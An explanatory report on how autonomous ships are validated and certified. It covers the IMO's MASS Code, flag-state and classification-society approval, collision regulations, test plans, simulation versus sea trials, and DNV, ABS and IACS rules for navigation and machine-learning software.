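# Assurance of autonomous ships: validation, certification and the gap between laboratory testing and open-sea operation

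## What an autonomous ship is and who approves ships

An autonomous ship is a vessel in which software or people ashore do part of the work that an onboard crew used to do. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship, or MASS. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines this as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", so a ship with a full crew can qualify if software steers it around traffic for part of the voyage. Automation counts only if it replaces or augments a function that the crew would otherwise perform. In practice, the authority that registers the ship decides whether the Code covers it, because the Code applies only where that authority finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

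IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited but reports a growing number of successful trials. The IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, and it has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026.

### From sensor to rudder

Navigation software works as a chain that starts with sensors, and an error in an early step passes to every later one. Radar measures the distance and direction of whatever returns an echo. Cameras, and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), cover the area closer to the ship. Satellite positioning and a compass give the ship's own position and heading. A receiver picks up signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which other ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed.

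Tracking software then links successive detections of the same object and estimates where that object is going. Decision software uses these tracks to work out which vessels will come too close and how soon, and picks a course and speed that keep the ship clear of them and of shallow water. A controller turns the chosen course and speed into rudder angles and engine orders, and corrects them when wind, waves and current push the ship off course.

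Suppose a small motor boat without AIS crosses ahead of the ship at night in a rough sea. The waves also return radar echoes, so the boat's echo comes and goes, and the tracker starts a track, loses it, and starts another with a slightly different course. The decision software receives only the track, so it may order a turn when the ship should have held its course, even though the radar, the tracker and the decision software have each passed their own tests.

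The IMO divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following and monitoring the route. Software can take over any one of these tasks while people do the rest.

### Levels of autonomy

Levels of autonomy differ in who decides and who can step in. With **decision support**, software advises and an officer on the bridge decides. A simple and common example is radar that plots other vessels and warns of a close approach. Under **remote control**, a person off the ship decides. In French trials, operators at the École Polytechnique near Paris controlled the *VN Rebel*, an 80-metre merchant ship from Toulon.

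**Supervised autonomy** means that software decides and acts while a qualified person watches and can take over. The Japanese car carrier *Iris Leader* tested this on a voyage from China to Japan in 2019, with its crew on board. Under **full autonomy**, software decides and acts with nobody ready to intervene. A ship that follows the IMO's Code cannot be fully autonomous, because IMO calls for a human master who is responsible in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Even the *Jin Dou Yun 0 Hao*, a 12.9-metre Chinese trial vessel with automatic navigation, had remote control.

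An earlier IMO scheme sorted whole ships into four degrees, from decision support to full autonomy. Two degrees covered remote control, one with seafarers on board and one without, but supervised autonomy had no separate category. The Code uses "modes of operation", which describe each function separately and can change during a voyage. A ship might steer itself in open water, be steered by a remote operator near the coast and rely on people on board for berthing. A ship's level of autonomy can therefore be defined only for a particular function at a particular stage of the voyage, and an approver needs evidence about the handovers between modes as well as the modes themselves.

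### How a conventional ship gets its certificates

Governments use the IMO to agree on conventions, but the IMO does not approve ships itself. The most important convention here is SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. According to the IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination*, a government that accepts a convention agrees to make it part of national law and enforce it. Some governments do this much better than others, and the IMO points to a highly significant difference in casualty rates and detentions by foreign ports between flags with a substantial and experienced maritime administration and flags without one.

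A ship's flag state, the country that has the ship on its register, is responsible for it. IMO texts call that country's authority the Administration. IMO's *Recognized Organizations* explains that SOLAS and other conventions give the job of surveying ships to the Administration's own officers but allow it to entrust the work to outside surveyors or to organisations it recognises. Many Administrations need this option because they lack the technical experience, staff or worldwide coverage to do everything themselves, according to *Classification societies* (2022) from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). Each flag state decides how much to delegate, and it should keep monitoring the organisations that act for it.

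Most of this delegated work goes to classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for ships and survey ships against them. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but the members of IACS class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. For a new ship, a society reviews the plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the makers of key components, attends the sea trials and then issues a certificate of class. Surveyors then examine the ship generally every year, more closely about halfway through a five-year cycle, and again at the end of the cycle in a renewal survey that can take weeks. Under SOLAS a ship must meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised society, or national standards that give equivalent safety. A ship that loses its class generally loses the related flag-state certificates too.

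According to IACS, a certificate of class attests that a ship complies with the classification society's rules, and is explicitly not a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness. Surveyors also work by sampling, and may go on board only once in twelve months. This is reasonable for a steel hull, because corrosion usually develops slowly and surveyors know from long experience where to look. Navigation software is harder to survey this way, because an update can change it between surveys and nobody has comparable experience of where its faults tend to lie.

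The countries that a ship visits also have powers over it. In port state control, officers inspect foreign ships in their ports. IMO's *Port State Control* calls this a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. An ordinary inspection only checks for valid certificates and other documents. Officers look more closely if they have clear grounds, for instance if the ship does not match its certificates or the crew do not know essential procedures, and they can detain the ship until the owner fixes the problems. A coastal state has narrower powers over ships that only pass through its territorial sea, but it may inspect one if it has clear grounds to believe that the ship broke pollution laws during its passage.

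Under this arrangement, assurance of an autonomous ship depends mostly on the original approval. An inspector in port can read a certificate and check that a radar works, but cannot easily find out what the software will do in traffic. If the ship has no crew, the inspector also has nobody on board to question.

### The navigator that nobody had to test

These surveys do not assess whether the ship's navigator makes good decisions. IACS lists the number and qualification of the crew and the ship's manoeuvring performance among the matters that generally fall outside classification. Ships are classed on the understanding that competent and qualified people load, operate and maintain them. This division is old. When insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London began to classify ships in the 1760s, they graded the hull and the equipment.

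A separate system covers officers' judgement. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications. The STCW Convention of 1978 sets minimum standards for seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, and national authorities certify officers against them. Because officers were certified separately, the surveyor could take their judgement for granted.

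That examination covered only a sample of situations, so it could not prove that an officer's decisions would be safe. The examiner also relied on ordinary human eyesight, time at sea, common sense about what other people are likely to do, and a wish to get home safely, none of which anyone needed to test. With these in place, a candidate who handles ten problems well will probably manage the eleventh. For software, that inference has to be justified separately, because a program can do well on ten encounters and fail on an eleventh that a person would find no harder.

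IMO acknowledges that its older instruments assumed a minimum crew on board. For example, Article III of the STCW Convention, in the treaty text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1984), applies it to seafarers "serving on board sea-going ships". Under the new Code, remote operators should hold qualifications at least as high. Software has no equivalent licence, so the ship's approvers must also assess how well it makes decisions. The Code's benchmark is the safety "expected of a conventional ship", which includes no figure for how often a certified officer makes a wrong decision, so approvers have no ready-made pass mark.

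### The collision regulations

Human officers and navigation software must follow the same rules, set out in the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972), or COLREG. Two power-driven vessels in sight of one another and at risk of collision can meet in three basic ways. In a head-on encounter, they are on opposite or nearly opposite courses, and each turns to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. In a crossing encounter, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead. In an overtaking encounter, the vessel approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the direction straight out from its side) must keep clear until it is well past. The vessel that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel and should act early and substantially.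 The other, called the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action, and must do so when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

These roles are easy to program for two ships in clear weather, but many of the other requirements are harder. Avoiding action must come "in ample time" and result in passing "at a safe distance", but the rules give no number for either. Rule 2 allows crews to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger and also holds them to "the ordinary practice of seamen". When vessels cannot see one another in fog, neither has the stand-on role, and each must take avoiding action if radar shows a risk of collision. Rule 6 requires officers to consider, when choosing a safe speed, that the sea state affects radar and that radar may not detect small vessels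 at an adequate range. Rule 7 warns against assumptions based on "scanty information". A developer has to turn these requirements into thresholds, and an approver has to decide whether the thresholds are good ones.

### Two kinds of rule, two kinds of test

COLREG also contains prescriptive rules, which specify a solution that a surveyor can check by measurement. For example, a power-driven vessel of 50 metres or more must carry a masthead light with a visible range of at least six miles. A goal-based rule specifies the result and leaves the solution to the designer. The IMO's Code takes this approach to navigation. Its goal is "to provide for safe navigation". The functional requirements under that goal include that the system should "maintain adequate situational awareness". The Code breaks these requirements down into expected performances, such as continuous monitoring of all the information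 necessary for safe navigation.

Goal-based rules suit a young technology, since a rule that fixed the type and number of cameras today might soon prevent the use of better equipment. IACS argues more generally that such rules allow alternative designs with an equivalent level of safety. However, someone has to decide what "adequate" means for each ship and what evidence would show it. In conventional shipping, the classification societies settle much of this with detailed rules, drawing on many years of experience with similar ships. Such experience with navigation software is only beginning to accumulate.

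The evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification is testing to prove that a system meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. If a specification sets a maximum error for the tracker's estimate of another vessel's course, verification checks the tracker against that figure. Validation, as IMO defines it, is testing to prove that the ship and its systems are "effective, dependable and safe during real world operations", and that they satisfy the requirements for normal, abnormal and adverse conditions. A tracker can pass verification and fail validation because the specification left something out, such as rain or a tug towing a barge on a long line.

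The definition of validation is demanding, and the methods for meeting it are more modest. The Code lists detailed simulation, component testing, integration testing and system testing, with remote operators taking part in realistic scenarios. Most such evidence comes from settings in which someone chose the traffic, the weather and when to stop, whereas a ship in service will meet conditions that nobody arranged. Anyone who certifies an autonomous ship has to decide how far those results hold at sea.

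## The approval process in the IMO's code for autonomous ships

The Code sets out a procedure for this decision. The submitter is whoever seeks approval for the ship, and the Administration grants or refuses it. The Code specifies what the two should agree on before testing starts, which documents the submitter should hand over and what each certificate means. Nearly every provision uses the word "should", because no government has to apply the Code yet.

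### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS and to any remote operations centre from which people operate some or all of a ship's functions. It does not apply to passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. This invitation matters for trials because some trial vessels, such as the 12.9-metre *Jin Dou Yun 0 Hao*, are far below that size.

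A ship under the Code must still meet SOLAS and COLREG, and the Code adds provisions only for the functions that software or remote operators perform. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes the Code's first two parts, which include certificates, approval and risk assessment, as prescriptive, and the third part, which includes navigation, as goal-based. The Code therefore defines the paperwork fairly well but is much less clear about the standard of seamanship that the paperwork should demonstrate.

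### An example ship and its limits

Every step of the approval starts from the concept of operations, or ConOps, a document that describes what the ship does, where, in which modes and with which human roles. Suppose an owner wants to run a 90-metre container ship between two ports that are four hours apart along a coast. Software steers, nobody is on board, and an operator ashore watches and can take over. (The ship and its figures are invented, but the kinds of limit come from the model ConOps in the Code.)

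The ConOps includes the **operational envelope**, the capabilities and limits within which the whole ship can operate safely. This ship's envelope allows winds up to 15 metres per second and a significant wave height (the mean height of the highest third of waves) up to 2.5 metres. It also requires visibility of at least half a nautical mile, no more than eight other ships within six nautical miles, and a working data link to the shore.

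Each system on the ship has its own limits, which the Code calls its **operational design domain**. If the cameras need two miles of visibility, for example, and fog reduces it to one, the cameras are outside their domain. The ship is then in a **degraded state**, but it is still operating normally as the Code defines it, because the envelope allows it to continue on radar at a lower speed.

If the fog reduces visibility to below half a mile, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a **fallback state**, which is defined in advance and keeps the ship and everyone around it safe. In this example, the ship stops in a waiting area away from the main traffic and holds position with its thrusters. If the thrusters then fail and the ship drifts towards the shore, the fallback state has failed too, and the owner needs a **contingency plan**. Under this plan, the operator drops the anchor,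 calls a tug and warns the coastguard.

The IMO expects each system to detect whether it is within its own domain, so testers have to check how well the ship measures fog as well as how well its cameras perform. The fallback state is harder to test because the ship may need it when conditions are worse than the envelope allows, and a trial inside the envelope reveals little about whether it would work in those conditions.

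The owner could make approval easier by lowering the wave limit to 1.5 metres. The ship would then spend more days in port and leave its envelope more often when the weather worsened during a passage.

### The five steps

The Code builds on IMO's *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013), which offer two ways to justify an unconventional ship design. A submitter can compare the design with existing ones, using performance criteria that both should meet, or analyse its risks and compare the result with overall risk criteria. Both methods are difficult to apply to navigation software, because the comparison needs a measure of how well human officers perform and the risk analysis needs failure rates for software that has hardly been in service.

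The table shows how the Code adapts this procedure. The steps can overlap, and most documents go back and forth several times.

| Step | What the submitter supplies | What the Administration decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | ConOps, first design documents, high-level risk assessment, draft approval basis, register of actions | Whether to accept the approval basis |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, fuller design documents, summary of which tasks people and machines perform, regulatory gap analysis, verification and validation plan | Whether the concept is sound, and what conditions the final design must meet |
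| 3. Testing, simulation and other methods | Test procedures in advance, then reports that link the results to the plan | Whether the tests follow the plan, and whether to issue provisional certificates |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, updated risk assessment, test evidence, summary of the equivalence justifications, proposed survey requirements | Whether to approve the ship for its initial survey and certificate |
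| 5. Operation | Operational records at surveys, and a new risk assessment for any part of the ConOps that changes | Whether the approval still holds, and how much work to repeat |

The **approval basis** matters most for the evidence because it turns a word like "adequate" into a criterion that a ship can fail in a test. Under the IMO guidelines of 2013, it defines the scope of the analysis and the evaluation criteria. For the example ship, it might require the software to keep a stated distance from other vessels in a stated set of encounters. The Administration defines the approval basis under those guidelines, but under the Code the submitter makes the first proposal of the criteria by submitting the approval basis for the Administration's approval.

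The IMO expects the approval basis to change a great deal during the process, and allows updates in response to test results. This is sensible when a test reveals a hazard that nobody had thought of. However, a submitter could also ask to relax a criterion that the ship has just failed, and the only check on that is the Administration's judgement.

The **regulatory gap analysis** lists every point where the ship departs from an existing rule and links each one to the risk assessment to explain why the alternative is as safe. If a rule assumes that an officer can see the water ahead from the bridge, the owner of the example ship has to explain which cameras replace that view and what happens when they fail. The analysis covers only departures from written rules, so it doesn't include the loss of unwritten practices, such as an officer's habit of slowing down when something looks odd.

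Under the IMO guidelines, preliminary approval requires at least a structured workshop to identify hazards, with no "showstoppers" among the results. It may help an owner to raise money, but it does not mean final approval will follow. The Administration can authorise a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, to act for it. The authorisation should list the decisions the Administration keeps for itself, such as agreeing to the evaluation criteria and giving final approval.

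Under the same guidelines, Administrations should not normally allow procedures to replace safety in the design. This principle is somewhat harder to apply to autonomous ships, whose safety can depend on operational measures such as a wave limit in the ConOps or an instruction to the operator ashore to watch more closely in fog. For the fog instruction, an approver who follows the guidelines should ask why the owner could not improve the radar instead.

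After the initial survey, the ship receives a MASS Safety Certificate, and its remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The ship's certificate states that its autonomous or remotely operated functions "have been demonstrated to be safe", a much stronger statement than that in a certificate of class. An attached record describes the ConOps, the division of tasks between people and machines, the departures from existing rules and the survey requirements. The record's listed contents do not include the approval basis or the test reports, so an inspector in a foreign port can read the ship's limits but not the evidence for them.

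Surveys then follow the usual SOLAS cycle, with additional surveys after major modifications. The IMO counts software updates as major modifications if they may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a system. This partly addresses the concern that an update could change a ship between surveys. But an update that makes the example ship turn later for crossing traffic might be compatible, secure and stable, and someone would still have to judge whether it was major. The Code also calls for a review of the ConOps after any software change, but does not specify how much retesting that involves.

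### What the test plan has to consider

The verification and validation plan is the last document of the second step, and the Administration approves it before the main tests begin. IMO lists eight matters for it to consider, given here with examples for the container ship:

1. High-risk functions and components from the risk assessment, such as the detection of small boats.
2. Boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints, such as the ship's behaviour right at the 2.5-metre wave limit.
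3. Cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components.
4. Incorrect or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, such as an AIS message that arrives a minute late.
5. The system's reaction to faults and failures, such as the loss of a radar.
6. Fail-safe modes and fallback states.
7. Operational procedures for the tests themselves.
8. Precautions to ensure that the tests add no hazards of their own.

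Most of the list concerns faults and bad data. Traffic and weather are not listed, and enter the plan only if the risk assessment or the boundary conditions include them. A submitter could therefore address all eight matters with a plan that includes very few encounters in rough water, and the Administration would have to notice the omission.

### Full-scale tests and bad weather

The IMO recommends model tests or simulations to check the control system before a full-scale test of the ship, but says that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". To allow full-scale tests, an Administration can issue provisional certificates, which let the ship start operating in a specified area for a specified period. Before that, the submitter must have tested the individual systems, and the Administration must have accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design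 documents.

At the committee's session in May 2026, IMO recorded uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text assigns the task to the Administration, meaning the flag state, but does not specify how the coastal state should consent to tests in its waters.

A ship on trial also needs extra layers of protection, such as a mode of operation that differs from the final design. The example ship might sail with two officers on the bridge. This makes the trial safer but weakens the evidence, because if the officers take over at every doubtful moment, nobody learns what the software and the operator ashore would have done.

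The provisions conflict most in bad weather. Under the Code, validation has to cover normal, abnormal and adverse conditions, simulation should not replace full-scale tests, and the tests should not create new hazards. But to find out whether the container ship avoids an unlit fishing boat at night in 2.5-metre waves, testers have to put a boat in its path. Using an uncrewed, remotely controlled boat reduces the danger, but the testers still have to wait for the waves. If waves exceed two metres on one day in twenty, a 30-day trial will include an average of 1.5 such days, and a summer trial probably fewer.

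Combinations of conditions are harder still to arrange. The Code requires submitters to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. An earlier draft gave the example of heavy weather in darkness, when waves clutter the radar and cameras pick up little. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS, 2026) proposed deleting the example because the Code rarely gives any, and the adopted text omits it. The requirement remains, but the text no longer prompts submitters to test this combination.

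The Code's sentence about simulation can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, every condition that a submitter simulates also needs a full-scale test, which would make most severe conditions impossible to approve. On a looser reading, a submitter can use simulation for conditions too dangerous or rare to test at sea, but cannot rely on simulation alone. The looser reading seems more plausible, because the sentence comes straight after one that allows "an element of simulation-based testing" and because the Administration may approve other methods on request.

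Under the looser reading, the evidence for the worst conditions will often be indirect. An Administration could limit the envelope to the weather that the ship met during its trial, or extend the provisional certificate through a winter. Otherwise, it has to accept simulations of rough seas from a simulator that has been checked against the real ship only in calmer ones. The Code sets no level of accuracy for such a simulator. The IMO guidelines call for the models, the input data and an assessment of errors and uncertainty, so an Administration that follows them can at least ask how much the simulator's errors grow as the waves get higher.

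The Code also does not define abnormal or adverse conditions, although it defines normal operation as operation within the envelope. A submitter could treat 2.5-metre waves, the highest the envelope allows, as the adverse case. An approver concerned about the fallback state would want evidence from four-metre waves as well, since a forecast can be wrong and the ship may be two hours from port.

### No pass mark for avoiding collisions

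The chapter on navigation calls for a means to comply with COLREG and prevent collisions and groundings. Decisions to change course or speed should be timely, within safe operating limits and based on a risk assessment. They should not lead to another situation with "intolerable risk" to the ship, other ships or the marine environment. The IMO does not specify a minimum passing distance, the number of encounters to test or an acceptable failure rate.

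The definitions do not fill this gap. They define intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which is nearly circular. The draft that Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS reviewed had a more useful definition, based on risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test of whether further safety measures are worth their cost. The IMO guidelines also do not clearly specify when testing can stop. They call for an assessment of all hazards to the "level of confidence necessary to grant final approval", which leaves the approver to decide that level.

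The remaining yardstick is the general one, the safety "expected of a conventional ship". The same draft called for safety "equivalent to that expected" of such a ship. The four sponsors proposed removing the words "equivalent to that", citing the committee's earlier agreement not to use them and to return to the question once there was experience with the Code. The adopted wording omits them, although the annex on approval still calls for a summary of submitters' "equivalence justifications". An approver can reasonably wonder whether the ship has to match a conventional one or only meet some general expectation.

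The Code also leaves unclear which conventional ship should serve as the comparison. A new conventional ship with a rested and experienced crew is much safer than an old one with a tired crew. Nor does the Code settle whether an improvement in one respect can make up for a loss in another. The example ship has no crew on board to injure, so its total risk to life might be lower even if it were somewhat more likely to run down a kayak. The opening paragraph of the chapter on risk assessment makes this problem worse, because it names persons on board, the environment and the ship itself, but not people on other vessels. Other provisions do protect them, including those on collision avoidance and fallback states. An approver would do well to ask for a separate figure for the risk to other people.

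### For and against goal-based wording

There are good reasons to leave the numbers out. A fixed passing distance would be excessive in a harbour and might be too small for two fast ships in open water. A fixed list of test encounters would tempt developers to tune their software to the list. Numbers chosen in 2026 would also rest on very little experience, and could create the unintended barriers to new technology that the Code's stated objectives include avoiding.

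The main drawback is that two Administrations can ask for very different evidence about the same ship and both follow the Code. Developers therefore cannot know in advance how much testing will be enough. The submitter will usually understand its software better than the Administration does, and the difference will be largest where the Administration is small. In the May discussion, IMO recorded the view that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships effectively. An owner could look for the least demanding flag. The Code offers some protection against changing flags later, since the certificate lapses on transfer and the new Administration should be fully satisfied before it issues another.

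Open wording is much easier to justify for designs than for tests. Every submitter could run a common set of encounters in addition to its own without having to fit a particular camera. Nobody yet knows which encounters or scores predict safety at sea, and a poor pass mark could create false confidence. Administrations could still publish their criteria and results before this is known, which would show how much the standards differ. Under the Code, the submitter and the Administration are already meant to agree on evaluation criteria and an assessment plan, but they do not have to show these to anyone else.

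### The timetable and the experience-building phase

The Code is meant to become mandatory through a new chapter of SOLAS. IMO (2026) plans to develop the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. At the May session, several delegations called the timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to IMO, the working group on autonomous ships acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

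Before then, governments and industry will report how the voluntary Code works in practice during an experience-building phase. The *Brief* from ABS, the American classification society, describes the phase's purpose as monitoring real-world implementation to drive the development of the mandatory version. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it should work.

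South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on a similar phase for the convention on ships' ballast water. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories. The industry association One Sea asked for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Some delegations wanted to keep the reporting from becoming too burdensome. That concern is fair, but a short form is unlikely to capture the details of a near miss.

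The committee's next session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of 5 December it had decided nothing about the experience-building phase. The draft instructions for its working group call for a framework, a reporting template with defined data fields, and specifications for a shared data repository. They also include detailed requests to the IMO bodies that will review the Code.

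If the committee agrees on all this in December, work on the mandatory text, which begins in 2028, will have only one or two years of reports to draw on, from a small number of ships. Meanwhile, each Administration decides for itself what to collect. The Code requires a ship to keep its logged data for only 30 days, so the records of early near misses could disappear before anyone has agreed on what to report.

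## What classification societies require

A flag state that follows the MASS Code will often ask a classification society to turn the Code's goals into documents the society can review and tests it can attend. For navigation software, the societies' rules mostly describe a process in which the developer proposes what to test and what counts as a pass, and the society decides whether the proposal is good enough.

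### DNV's qualification process

The Norwegian society DNV published its first guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018 and has since updated it. According to DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, the guideline, DNV-CG-0264, covers navigation, engineering, safety and operations, along with remote operation centres and their data links. DNV uses the IMO's guidelines on alternatives and equivalents as its baseline and acts as a third-party verifier for the flag state and the company that submits the concept.

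DNV uses concept qualification for a whole vessel and system qualification for a single technology, such as a navigation aid or remote control of machinery. According to its *Autoremote vessels*, DNV assesses the ConOps, the philosophies for safety, design and maintenance, the verification and validation strategy, and the test reports in concept qualification. According to its *Autoremote systems*, a developer can have a system qualified for one vessel, which can lead to a product certificate, or independently of any vessel, which can lead to type approval.

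DNV's general method for qualifying new technology (DNV, 2019) shows how such an assessment works. Engineers start with a function and its target, identify the ways it could fail, choose a test or analysis for each failure, and collect the resulting evidence. On the container ship in the earlier example, the function might be to detect small boats at night. One possible failure is losing a boat's radar echo among echoes from waves. The test would be a trial with a small boat in rough water, and the evidence would be a record of the distances at which the radar detected it.

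With this method, an approver can trace any claim back to the test behind it, but a failure that nobody listed is not given a test. DNV aims for a complete list of failures, but no procedure can prove that a list is complete.

Some developers cannot write down their whole concept in advance because they may not know what they are going to do until they have "tried and failed a bit", as DNV engineer Are Jørgensen explains in DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. DNV can therefore evaluate the safety of a pilot phase separately, before it assesses the finished concept.

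### The AROS notations

Since 1 January 2025, DNV has also offered a family of class notations called AROS, for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships. They combine the guideline's qualification process with functional requirements, and classify a ship in three ways:

- **Function:** navigation, engineering, safety, or operations (the ship's particular mission).
- **Control category:** remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy.
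- **Control location:** on board, off the ship, or a hybrid of the two.

DNV gives the example of a vessel with the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). For navigation, software advises the crew in some parts of the voyage (DS, decision support) and steers under supervision in others (SA, supervised autonomy). People control the machinery remotely (RC). Control of both functions is hybrid (HC), so either the crew or operators elsewhere can take charge.

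DNV uses "full autonomy" somewhat loosely. Under its definition, a person can still override the software but does so only in exceptional circumstances.

The notation is useful to a port or a charterer because it shows who controls what, and from where. It does not include a wave limit or a measure of how well the ship avoids collisions. DNV's examples of functional requirements are also broad: the vessel should respond to abnormal events, and should monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the vessel.

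DNV's experience so far is mostly with vessels smaller than those the MASS Code is intended for. DNV reports that it has verified concepts for ferries, survey vessels, cargo vessels and uncrewed craft from 7 to 78 metres long.

### How ABS decides how much to test

ABS links the amount of testing to a risk category. Its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) defines risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, but the matrix that assigns the category combines the consequence of a failure with how closely a person supervises the function, and omits frequency.

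In ABS's example, navigation and collision avoidance are in the most serious of three consequence categories, which covers functions whose failure could immediately endanger people, the vessel or the environment. If an officer on board watches such a function continuously, ABS rates it as low risk. If the officer checks it only periodically or when the system prompts them, the risk is medium. With nobody on board, the risk is high, even if an operator ashore watches continuously. The container ship would be high risk, but low risk if the owner put an officer on the bridge to watch the software continuously.

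A developer can test the critical software of a low-risk function by either simulation or physical tests, but has to use both for medium- and high-risk functions. The low rating is reasonable only if the officer notices a bad decision in time to correct it. ABS assumes this in its matrix for every ship with continuous supervision on board.

The submitter gives ABS a description of the function, the ConOps, the risk category, a risk assessment and its plan, a test programme, a survey programme and a procedure for managing changes. ABS reviews all of these. Testing starts with individual systems, moves to connected systems before and after installation, and ends with the whole function. Surveyors attend the tests that ABS selects during its review. If the ship has a remote station, one surveyor attends on the ship and another at the station.

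ABS accepts three kinds of simulation. In a model-in-the-loop test, both the ship's equipment and its controller are models. In a software-in-the-loop test, the real control code runs on an emulated controller. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the final controller runs the final software and receives signals from a simulated ship. These tests are good for finding coding errors and wrong responses to faults, but their value for assessing performance in rough water depends on how well the simulator reproduces those conditions.

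The final tests should cover every scenario in the ConOps, look for unintended effects when systems work together, and demonstrate the effects of rare but severe failures. ABS requires a demonstration in the proposed operational setting, but also allows the final tests to use a simulated environment as close as possible to the real one. This probably means that some demonstration must take place at sea and simulation can cover the rest. ABS lists extreme waves, storms and fog among the hazards to consider, but its testing rules don't specify a sea state, number of encounters or passing distance, so the submitter's test programme must specify them.

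The 2024 requirements do not cover uncrewed operation as such, and ABS considers uncrewed vessels case by case. In December 2026 it published separate requirements for small uncrewed vessels. Schuler (2026), in *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*, reports that they apply to vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate without crew or passengers. They cover structure, machinery, autonomous functions and fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose independent third-party certification instead of class. The container ship would be too large for these requirements, so ABS would still have to consider its uncrewed operation case by case.

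### Common rules for ship software

Members of IACS apply a common set of rules, UR E22, to ships' computer systems. The current revision, IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), applies to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. It sorts systems into three categories by the consequences of failure. Entertainment systems are normally in Category I, machinery alarm systems in Category II, and propulsion and steering controls in Category III.

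For Categories II and III, the supplier tests the system internally and then repeats a representative selection of those tests in front of the society. This factory test normally uses the project's own software on the hardware that will go on board. The society approves the test programme beforehand. It also approves and attends tests of the installed system and of all the connected systems together.

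After delivery, the owner is responsible for changes unless it appoints someone else. Before each change, an impact analysis determines how critical the change is, what to test and whether the society has to approve it in advance. If advance approval is not required, the society normally checks the records only at the next annual survey. ABS is stricter about autonomous functions and requires owners to submit modifications of approved systems for review and approval.

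UR E22 excludes systems that statutory regulations cover, such as the navigation equipment that SOLAS requires. These common rules therefore apply to the rudder controller but not to the mandatory radar. ABS partly fills this gap by applying its own rules for Category II and III systems to the software of autonomous functions. A low-risk function needs to meet only the Category II rules, even if its failure could be immediately dangerous.

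The table compares these requirements. DNV is also a member of IACS, so UR E22 applies to the ships it classes as well.

| | ABS, 2024 requirements | DNV, guideline and AROS | IACS, UR E22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permanently installed autonomous or remote control functions | Navigation, engineering, safety and operations, on board and ashore | Control, alarm, monitoring, safety and internal communication systems |
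| Hazard analysis | Risk category and a full risk assessment | Risk-based qualification of the concept and its systems | Category by consequence, description of failure modes, and a risk assessment if the society requests one |
| Simulation | Model, software or hardware in the loop; enough alone for low-risk software | DNV assesses the submitter's verification and validation strategy | Simulated faults and equipment in factory tests |
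| Trials on the ship | Onboard integration tests, then final tests in a real or closely simulated environment | DNV assesses test reports and can evaluate pilot phases | Tests of installed and connected systems, with the society present |
| Software changes | ABS review, with earlier simulation tests repeated after upgrades | DNV assesses the maintenance philosophy; UR E22 covers the systems in its scope | Impact analysis, tests, a way to restore the old version, and records for surveyors |

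### Machine learning

Many of these rules assume that engineers can specify what the software should do and then check that it does. This is harder for a program that learned to recognise boats from thousands of images. DNV has a general recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, and ABS includes requirements for machine learning in its rules for autonomous functions.

ABS requires every developer to document the source and quality of its data and how it trained and evaluated the model. The developer proposes acceptance criteria and submits them for review. The training and test data should be independent but have similar statistical properties. This is standard practice, but if both sets of images come from calm harbours in summer, a high score is weak evidence that the model will work in January with spray on the lens.

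For medium-risk functions, ABS also requires the developer to record model versions, monitor the model in service and provide alarms for its performance. For high-risk functions, it adds a risk assessment, simulations that are as comprehensive as possible, and trials that include damaged sensors.

ABS calls for a test plan that identifies all the operational situations a function may encounter. In its provisions on machine learning, it accepts that simulations and trials cannot test every condition, so for high-risk functions it calls for a "model operation envelope", a stated range of conditions, inputs and reasonable decisions. If the system leaves this range, it must raise an alert and then switch to a fail-safe action or hand control to the operator.

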